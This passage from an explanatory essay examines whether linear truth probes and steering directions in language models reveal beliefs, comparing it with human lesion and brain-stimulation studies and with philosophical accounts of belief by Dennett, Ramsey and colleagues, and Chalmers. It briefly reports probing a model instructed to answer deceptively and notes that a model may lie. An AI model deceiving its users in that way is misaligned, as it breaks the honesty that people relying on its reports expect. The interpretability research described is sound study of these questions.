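They then shifted the middle group along directions from their probes, adding them for false statements and subtracting them for true ones. All the test statements were about Spanish translations, a subject they had not trained the probes on. The effect is the share of the normal gap between true and false statements that the shift closes. If the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.3, the effect is (0.3 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.7.

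| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

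The large effects in the first row show that a direction found with sentences about cities can change a model's verdicts on Spanish translations. The second row shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence. The two methods classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13B model the logistic regression direction had roughly half the effect of the other, or less.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the idea that these directions represent truth. Its direction comes from the texts that differ only in likelihood, yet it moved false statements most of the way to "TRUE" in both models. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true translations are also more probable. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the true ones tend to be improbable, would test this explanation.

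Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models' own answers more truthful. The attention step in each layer has several parallel parts called heads. The researchers trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B, using right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions. They picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output along its difference of means as the model wrote each word.

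The share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. In two instruction-tuned models, it rose from 32.7% to 66.6% (Alpaca) and from 55.6% to 88.6% (Vicuna). Some of the gain came from uninformative answers, because "I have no comment" counts as true. But Li and colleagues' combined score for truth and informativeness implies that Vicuna's share of informative answers fell only from about 93% to 84%, which is too small a drop to explain its 33-point gain.

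A shift in a random direction had almost no effect, giving 32.3% true answers, compared with 45.1% for the difference of means in the same test. But the random shift also disturbed the model's word predictions much less, so it is a weak test of whether the disturbance itself raised the score. When LLaMA-7B ranked listed answers by probability, the intervention barely changed its accuracy, which went from 25.7% to 25.9%. The intervention therefore seems to have changed how the model wrote more than the probabilities it gave the listed answers. With the same directions, accuracy on three other question sets rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

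### When a push works for the wrong reason

If shifting a model's activations along a direction changes its output, then later layers respond to that direction, but the model may never use it without the intervention. Li and colleagues shifted each head's activations by 15 times their standard deviation along the direction, which probably moved them far outside the range that ordinary text produces.

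Researchers can also find directions that work by searching for them. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, trained directions so that adding one would make a model answer "Yes" to false statements and removing it would make the model answer "No" to true ones, while leaving unrelated replies alone. In all five models tested, removing a single trained direction made at least 98.6% of the correct answers wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions drawn from a set of five at right angles to one another also changed every answer, which makes it hard to call any one of them *the* truth direction. The directions may also have changed how readily the model says "Yes" rather than its assessment of the statement. Asking for "No" when a statement is true and "Yes" when it is false would control for this, much as brain researchers swap the response buttons.

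Even a direction that passes every test so far can be misleading. Suppose a model has three activations:

- The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it.
- The second is always 0.
- The third is also 1 or −1, and the model answers "true" if twice the second activation plus the third is positive.

A probe that adds the first two activations classifies every statement correctly. Adding the direction (1, 1, 0) to a false statement's activations changes them from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). This raises the model's score from −1 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and changes its answer to "true". Removing the direction from a true statement's activations changes them to (0.5, −0.5, 1) and lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the model's answer normally comes from the third activation, which neither intervention changes.

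*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion in a similar small network and gives a way to detect it. The researcher splits the direction into a part that has no effect on later layers and a part that does, then copies only the second part from one input to another. In the example, this replaces one 0 with another, so the output doesn't change and the illusion is revealed. If copying this part had about the same effect as copying the full direction, that would be evidence that the network normally uses the direction.

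### What removal leaves behind

Removal has the opposite weakness, because it may leave the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a model that stores the same value in two activations. If a probe uses the first, removing its direction disables that probe, but a new probe can use the second. Jiang tested this on models that track simple quantities, such as how many brackets are open. New probes trained after the removal matched the original accuracy, in one case reaching 0.988 compared with 0.987 before.

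Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Removing them all lowered two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for the same number of random directions. In one of these models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, and many researchers would have taken that as proof that the model didn't need the information. Jiang's tasks did not involve truth, but truth probes also find several usable directions, so the same mistake is possible with them.

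*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B. When the model was instructed to answer deceptively, this direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features, drawn here from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer than one.

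The table shows what happened when they removed 16 features of each kind.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

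Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as removing the features high on both lists, but changed half as many answers. Part of what a probe detects therefore has little effect on the output. Removing larger sets of features high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers.

The title overstates the result, however. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction has a causal effect. The features in the first row did almost as well, and the researchers chose them using only the probe and the activations, not the model's answers. Choosing features by their alignment alone failed. That method ignores whether a feature is ever active.

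Tiwari and colleagues also cite the direction of the changes as evidence of cause. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800, so if both answers had been equally easy to change, about 80 of the 90 changes would still have been from "True" to "False". The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one kind of instruction.

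### Damage and stimulation in people

Researchers can't add a direction to a person's brain activity, but they can study people with brain damage. Asp and colleagues tested the false tagging theory, which builds on Gilbert's claim that people at first believe whatever they understand. According to the theory, people can doubt an idea only when the prefrontal cortex attaches a "false tag", a kind of emotional marker, to it. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) should therefore make people more credulous.

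Researchers showed advertisements to 18 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), 21 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 10 healthy people. The results came from six of the advertisements, all based on real ones that the US Federal Trade Commission had found misleading. One promoted the "American Quality" of luggage made in Mexico. Three of the six ended with a disclaimer that contradicted the misleading claim. Participants later rated what they believed, from memory, on a scale from 1 (the misleading claim) to 7 (its opposite).

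The average was 3.89 for people with vmPFC damage, 5.25 for those with other damage and 5.10 for healthy people. The two patient groups differed by about 1.4 standard deviations, a large difference. People with vmPFC damage were also more credulous when there was a disclaimer, and more willing to buy the products. Their injuries were on average more than twice as large as those of the other patients, but injury size did not predict credulity once the analysis took location into account. The two patient groups had similar intelligence and memory scores.

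A later article, *Benefit of the doubt*, describes the effect as specific to the location of the damage. This slightly overstates the finding, because Asp and colleagues left out people whose prefrontal damage was mainly outside the vmPFC, and such damage might have the same effect.

It is also unclear how much the experiment reveals about judging sentences true or false. People with vmPFC damage averaged 3.89, close to the midpoint of the scale, so they were less sceptical than the others but not convinced. They may have been worse at noticing that an advertiser had a motive to mislead, or more inclined to agree with anything. The experiment included no honest advertisements for comparison. Asking the same patients to judge statements such as "The Sun is a planet" and "The Sun is a star" would show whether they have trouble rejecting plain falsehoods.

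vmPFC activity drops further when healthy people reject a statement. Bruns and colleagues consider this consistent with the false tagging theory, although one might expect a region that produces doubt to become more active then.

No brain stimulation study appears to have tested how people judge ordinary statements. The closest is *Posterior medial frontal cortex and threat-enhanced religious belief* (Holbrook, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used magnetic pulses on 96 students to reduce activity either in the posterior medial frontal cortex, which responds to errors and threats, or in a visual area as a control. The students then wrote about their own death or their morning routine, and rated religious claims from 1 to 8, including one that some people go to heaven.

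Among students who wrote about death, agreement averaged 4.32 after stimulation of the frontal area and 5.59 after stimulation of the visual area (*p* = 0.038). Among those who wrote about their morning, the averages were 4.39 and 4.54. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that the frontal area strengthens religious belief in response to a threat. But the effect of stimulation did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.207), so the data don't establish that the reminder of death mattered. The study also excluded atheists and very devout believers, whose answers might have been harder to shift.

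The review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that, in another experiment, stimulating the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, made people 6.8% better at detecting when a speaker was lying.

The causal evidence is much stronger for language models. Researchers can shift a chosen direction at a chosen word, reverse the shift, and compare that direction with others on hundreds of statements. The main uncertainty is whether the model uses that direction when nobody interferes. In people, the evidence concerns whole brain regions with many functions. Injuries are not assigned at random, and Holbrook and colleagues note that their stimulation can't distinguish between parts of the frontal area they targeted. Neither experiment changed the pattern of activity a decoder had learned to detect, so even a large effect would not show that the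 brain uses that pattern.

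## When a decoded state counts as a belief

Even when a decoder detects activity that represents a person's verdicts and guides what the person says, philosophers disagree about whether it has found a belief. The question is hardest when the decoder's output contradicts what someone sincerely says.

One test case is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of Sam, an art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Perhaps Sam knows they are poor and is being loyal, or perhaps love has blinded him and he really thinks they are good. Both explanations fit everything Sam has ever done or will do. Suppose researchers train a decoder on Sam's verdicts about other subjects, then show him the sentence "My son's paintings are good". Sam sincerely answers "yes", but the decoder outputs "no".

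### Writing in the brain

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, asked whether a brain scientist could read Sam's beliefs directly from his brain. The scientist would first match brain states with beliefs that Sam's behaviour makes obvious, then use those matches to work out beliefs that his behaviour doesn't reveal. Researchers who train a decoder on known answers and apply it to unknown ones follow the same plan.

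Dennett, who reprinted the essay in *Brainstorms* (1981), set six conditions for the brain to contain such "writing":

1. The code has a grammar, so that someone who knows its rules and vocabulary can read new sentences in it.
2. Different sentences in the code differ physically.
3. Instruments can detect those differences.
4. The decoded beliefs mostly fit what the person evidently believes.
5. Some mechanism in the brain reads the code and uses it to control behaviour.
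6. The decoded beliefs are mostly consistent with one another.

The grammar matters because it lets a reader interpret patterns they haven't seen before. For example, a row of nine light bulbs has 2⁹ = 512 on-off patterns, enough to represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, anyone who learns the rule can read every number. If someone matches patterns to numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but learning 500 of the patterns doesn't reveal which number each of the other 12 stands for. Decoders of truth judgements avoid this problem because the researcher supplies the sentence and the decoder only has to predict the verdict.

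On the fourth condition, Dennett warns that a code may carry information that isn't the person's own, and cites a discovery about locusts. Scientists can read the position of a locust's wings from an accurate code in its nerves, but the locust doesn't use that information, since it flies just as well when researchers block the code and substitute random signals.

The sixth condition makes it hard to write a single belief into a brain. Suppose a scientist rewires Tom, an only child, to believe "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may realise he has no brother, or may claim to be an only child with an older brother. Dennett argues that in either case Tom has not acquired the belief, because having it requires many other beliefs that fit with it. In a later spoken version on Big Think, Dennett adds that the person might make up missing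 details, such as that the brother is a taxi driver called Alfonso.

Dennett's main objection to brain writing is that people believe too many things. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly. But people also believe endlessly many other things, such as that salt isn't green and that tweed coats aren't made of salt. A brain has no room for infinitely many sentences, so it would have to store some and deduce the others when needed. The mechanism for deducing them would need information about what follows from what. If that information also consisted of stored sentences, the mechanism would need a further mechanism to use them, and so on forever. The brain must therefore store at least some information in another form.

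This objection doesn't apply to judgements, because people make them one at a time. Dennett therefore finds brain writing more plausible for judgements than for beliefs. But reading Sam's judgements would not settle what Sam believes. Even if Sam's last thought were "I fathered a great artist", he could be deceiving himself. In Dennett's view, people are authorities on what they are judging and whether they are expressing it sincerely, but not on whether their judgements match their beliefs.

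Researchers usually train decoders on people's own answers, as Douglas and colleagues did with key presses. Sam answered "yes", so by that standard the decoder's "no" is a mistake. To trust the decoder over Sam about what Sam believes, researchers would need evidence that the decoder had learned to detect beliefs and not only to predict answers.

### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, considered a more radical possibility, that there are no beliefs to find. Their argument has four premises:

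1. Everyday talk about beliefs amounts to a theory of how the mind works. In this theory, each belief is a separate state with its own meaning, and it can cause behaviour or further beliefs.
2. In certain neural networks, no separate state stores any one proposition.
3. Networks of this kind are the best account of human memory as psychology describes it, not just of the wiring underneath.
4. When a better theory contains nothing that resembles what the old theory described, the old theory's objects don't exist. Chemists drew this conclusion about phlogiston, the substance that supposedly escaped from burning things. Copernicus, by contrast, corrected people's ideas about the planets without showing that there were none.

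If all four premises are true, beliefs don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues claimed only that if the third is true, the existence of beliefs is in serious doubt. They did not argue that it is true.

They supported the first premise with examples such as one about Inspector Clouseau. A butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have reached this conclusion only from his belief about the train, even though his belief about the hotel could also have led him to it.

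For the second premise, they trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, ten of them true and six false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encoded the subject and eight the predicate, as in these examples:

| Proposition | Subject | Predicate | Target output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | 0 (false) |
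| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | 1 (true) |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

Every unit in such a network connects to every unit in the next layer, which gives 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connection weights. The network also has five biases, which are constants added at the hidden and output units. These 73 numbers hold everything it has learned, and the propositions share them. For example, "Dogs have fins" switches on six inputs, and "Dogs have fur" switches on the same six and two more, so every weight that helps the network classify the first as false also affects its output for the second.

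Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference corresponded to the new proposition. It would be hard to say what all networks that accept "Dogs have fur" have in common, whereas in common-sense psychology the people who believe it form a natural group.

Ramsey and colleagues answered several objections, including that the network might store propositions separately in some hidden way, as a computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory and still delete only that sentence. They conceded that this kind of storage would seriously undermine their argument, but thought critics needed to show that it was likely.

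Another suggestion was that a belief is an activation pattern. "Dogs have fur" produced the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 in the network's four hidden units, and each of the other propositions produced its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last longer than activation patterns do. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even though they are usually thinking about something else, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

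Some critics therefore identified a belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern when it receives the proposition. A disposition lasts even when it is inactive, as sugar remains soluble when it is dry. But the same weights produce all of the network's dispositions, so according to Ramsey and colleagues, it makes no sense to say that Clouseau's disposition about the train caused his conclusion and the one about the hotel did not.

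Other philosophers reject the first premise. Bogdan (2015) argues that everyday psychology is a practice of sharing and using information about other people, which doesn't commit anyone to a particular design of the mind. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes the related point that a science can fail to support everyday ideas without refuting them, just as quantum physics doesn't show that there are no tables. Stich, one of the three who proposed the argument, later co-wrote *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994), which argues that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous. These replies weaken the argument, but they still have to account for the Clouseau example, because people do ask which of two beliefs led someone to a conclusion and expect an answer.

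### Does a truth direction answer the argument?

Researchers can read a truth direction in a language model, and pushing activations along it can change the model's verdicts. But this is not enough to show that the model has the kind of state Ramsey and colleagues thought was missing, because the small network they used to make their argument already had a truth direction. Its output unit takes a weighted sum of the four hidden activations, as a linear probe would, and this sum separates all ten true propositions from all six false ones.

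The truth direction isn't enough for a belief because it marks a proposition as accepted without identifying which proposition it is. "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" both fall at the "true" end. On the common-sense view, each belief must be a separate state that can have effects on its own.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a belief as having two parts, an attitude and a proposition. Believing that a war has started and having the goal of starting one are different attitudes to much the same proposition. A truth direction reveals at most the attitude. On Chalmers's account, a network would encode judgements in its activations and lasting beliefs in its weights. Truth probes read activations, so they would detect judgements. Ramsey and colleagues' reply about kangaroos therefore applies to these probes too.

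Some methods do identify propositions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name went with which country. Together, the probes could produce "Greg lives in Italy". This comes closer to Dennett's first condition, because separate probes for the parts can in principle read new combinations. However, these facts were in the model's prompt, so the probes didn't show how the model stores what it learned in training.

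Editing a model's stored facts tests the argument more directly. Meng and colleagues (2022), whose work Chalmers also describes, found a middle layer in GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the completion became "Rome". The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit changed related answers, as a new belief should. But the model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". In this it resembles Tom, who can mention a brother in Cleveland but can't answer questions about him. The experiment is some evidence that language models store facts more separately than the 1990 network did, but not as separately as common sense seems to require.

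### Four standards for language models

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes a practical test of whether a state in a language model is enough like a belief to be worth calling one. The four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing a model to scanning a person's brain while the person considers a claim.

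Accuracy requires the decoded verdicts to be mostly right on settled questions the model should be able to answer. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and a state that is usually wrong about simple facts could not do that. A probe that scores highly on such questions would meet the standard, even if it detects what most Westerners believe. The equivalent test for a brain decoder would compare its output with the facts on questions everyone can answer. Douglas's decoders would probably do well if their high scores hold up.

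This standard can't settle Sam's case, because Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed questions, and the quality of a painting is usually disputed. We also shouldn't accept the decoder's result just because the paintings are mediocre, since an experienced critic's brain might register a painting's flaws even if the critic sincerely regards them as strengths.

Coherence requires the verdicts to fit together. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95, it should give the negation about 0.05. It should also give the same probability to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and work on sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test this without knowing whether the sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Early truth probes failed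 on sentences with "not", and later ones did better. Researchers have not tested Douglas's decoders in this way, and a decoder that relied on the N400 would fail on the robin sentences.

Researchers could test whether Sam's decoded answers are coherent by adding sentences such as "My son's paintings are bad" and "Museums are right to reject my son's work". If the decoder output "yes" for both while Sam sincerely answered "no", the original disagreement would be less likely to be a random error.

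Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across topics. A direction that meant "true" for cities but "false" for numbers would fail, even if it perfectly separated true statements from false ones within each topic. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this standard is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth differently for each topic, but researchers then couldn't read its beliefs about a new one. A decoder would meet the standard if it transferred well to topics left out of its training data. Nobody has tested Douglas's decoders on new topics. Sam's case depends on this standard because the researchers trained the decoder on topics about which Sam had no reason for self-deception.

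The use requirement is that the model rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which of two similar record players, priced at $50 and $75, to buy to save money. Researchers then push the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false". If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, the state guides its advice as well as its verdicts. Interventions on truth directions have mostly changed verdicts or the truthfulness of answers, which is weaker evidence of use. Researchers have not yet tested a brain decoder this way.

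None of the four standards requires a state to last. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs in language models must be stable over time, partly because a standard model retains nothing in its weights from one conversation to the next. A probe could therefore meet all four standards while detecting only momentary judgements.

### Three views of what a belief is

What the decoder's "no" shows about Sam also depends on what a belief is. The table gives three common views.

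| View | What a belief is | What the decoder's "no" could show about Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | An inner state that represents something as being so and guides thought and action | That Sam doesn't believe the paintings are good, if the decoder detects that state |
| Interpretive | Whatever an interpreter must attribute to make the best sense of someone's behaviour | Nothing by itself, unless it helps to predict what Sam will do |
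| Dispositional | A set of tendencies to say, do and infer things | That some of Sam's tendencies may not fit Sam's answer |

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes an estimate by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that most philosophers of mind probably hold some form of the representational view. This view is the most favourable to the decoder because it allows an inner state to conflict with sincere speech. But the researchers would still have to show that they had found the right state. According to Chalmers, on many theories what a state represents depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. The decoder's accuracy is evidence only about the information the state carries. Sam's answer also has a cause in the brain, so the researchers would have to explain why the state they decoded is Sam's belief and the state that produced the answer is not.

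On Dennett's interpretive view, Sam believes that the paintings are good if attributing that belief to Sam predicts what Sam does. Since both explanations predict Sam's behaviour equally well, Dennett doubts that Sam must have one belief rather than the other. The decoder would matter if it predicted something new, such as Sam secretly swapping one of the son's paintings for a minor work by someone else, but the swap itself would then be evidence of what Sam believes.

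Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, who started interpretation from a person's behaviour, with David Lewis, who started from all the physical facts about the person. On Lewis's version, Sam's brain activity would count as evidence from the beginning, though only as part of those facts.

On the dispositional view, being ready to say "yes", buying the paintings and recommending them to friends are all part of Sam's believing that they are good. The decoder's "no" might reflect an opposing tendency, such as noticing a clumsy brushstroke and quickly looking away. If the tendencies conflict, Sam may partly believe that the paintings are good, and there may be no simple answer to whether Sam believes it. People who hold this view can also reply to Ramsey and colleagues that a belief doesn't have to be a separate cause.

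These views also have different implications for AI. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs on every viable interpretive view and on every viable dispositional view that doesn't require conscious experience. Some interpretive views might imply that thermometers have beliefs, which is one reason to add further conditions for belief.

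Under all three views, a decoder's output would be stronger evidence against what Sam says if the decoder had already been right about other people in a similar position. Researchers could record brain activity from people who sincerely say "yes" to a claim, such as that a new investment is safe, and later see who acts on it. If the people the decoder labelled "no" then kept their money elsewhere, it would have detected something that their words did not reveal. None of the brain decoders described above has such a track record.

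### Do a model's answers fit a single belief?

The interpretive view is easier to test on language models, because researchers can ask a model many questions about the same case. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models information about 500 patients and asked 16 questions about each. In three of these, the models had to say how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, and in the other 13 they had to make decisions that depended on this, such as whether to order a test. Smolin and Wilder did the same with 500 situations from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and 500 comparisons from social science experiments whose results the models had to predict.

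If a model acts as though it has a belief about a patient, a single number should predict all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number *z*, the model's degree of belief, which runs from 0 to 1. For each decision they assumed that

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b* log[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

where *P* is the probability that the model takes the action. They required *b* to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. Suppose that *b* = 3 and that *a* is set so that the model is evenly split when *z* is 1/3. It then orders the test eight times out of nine when *z* is 1/2, and only once in nine when *z* is 1/5.

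The researchers estimated *z* from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Some of the questions asked for the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability of disease was above one in three, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. All three should lead to the same choice. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest model's choices differed little between versions. Herrmann and Levinstein had argued that bets can't reveal a model's beliefs because a model can't receive the winnings. These results suggest that imaginary bets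 are still informative, at least with capable models.

In the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. On the interpretive view, this favours the model's report over a probe that contradicts it. If a capable model says that a disease is likely and makes decisions to match, a probe whose output is "no" has probably detected something other than the model's belief. This may not hold when a model is lying, because the tasks gave the models no reason to mislead anyone. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

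It is also unclear whether such a belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason five times about each of 30 cases per subject, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The weights were the same every time, so they did not determine the degree of belief on their own. A probe that contradicts a model's answer in one run may therefore be detecting a judgement that the same model would reverse after different reasoning.
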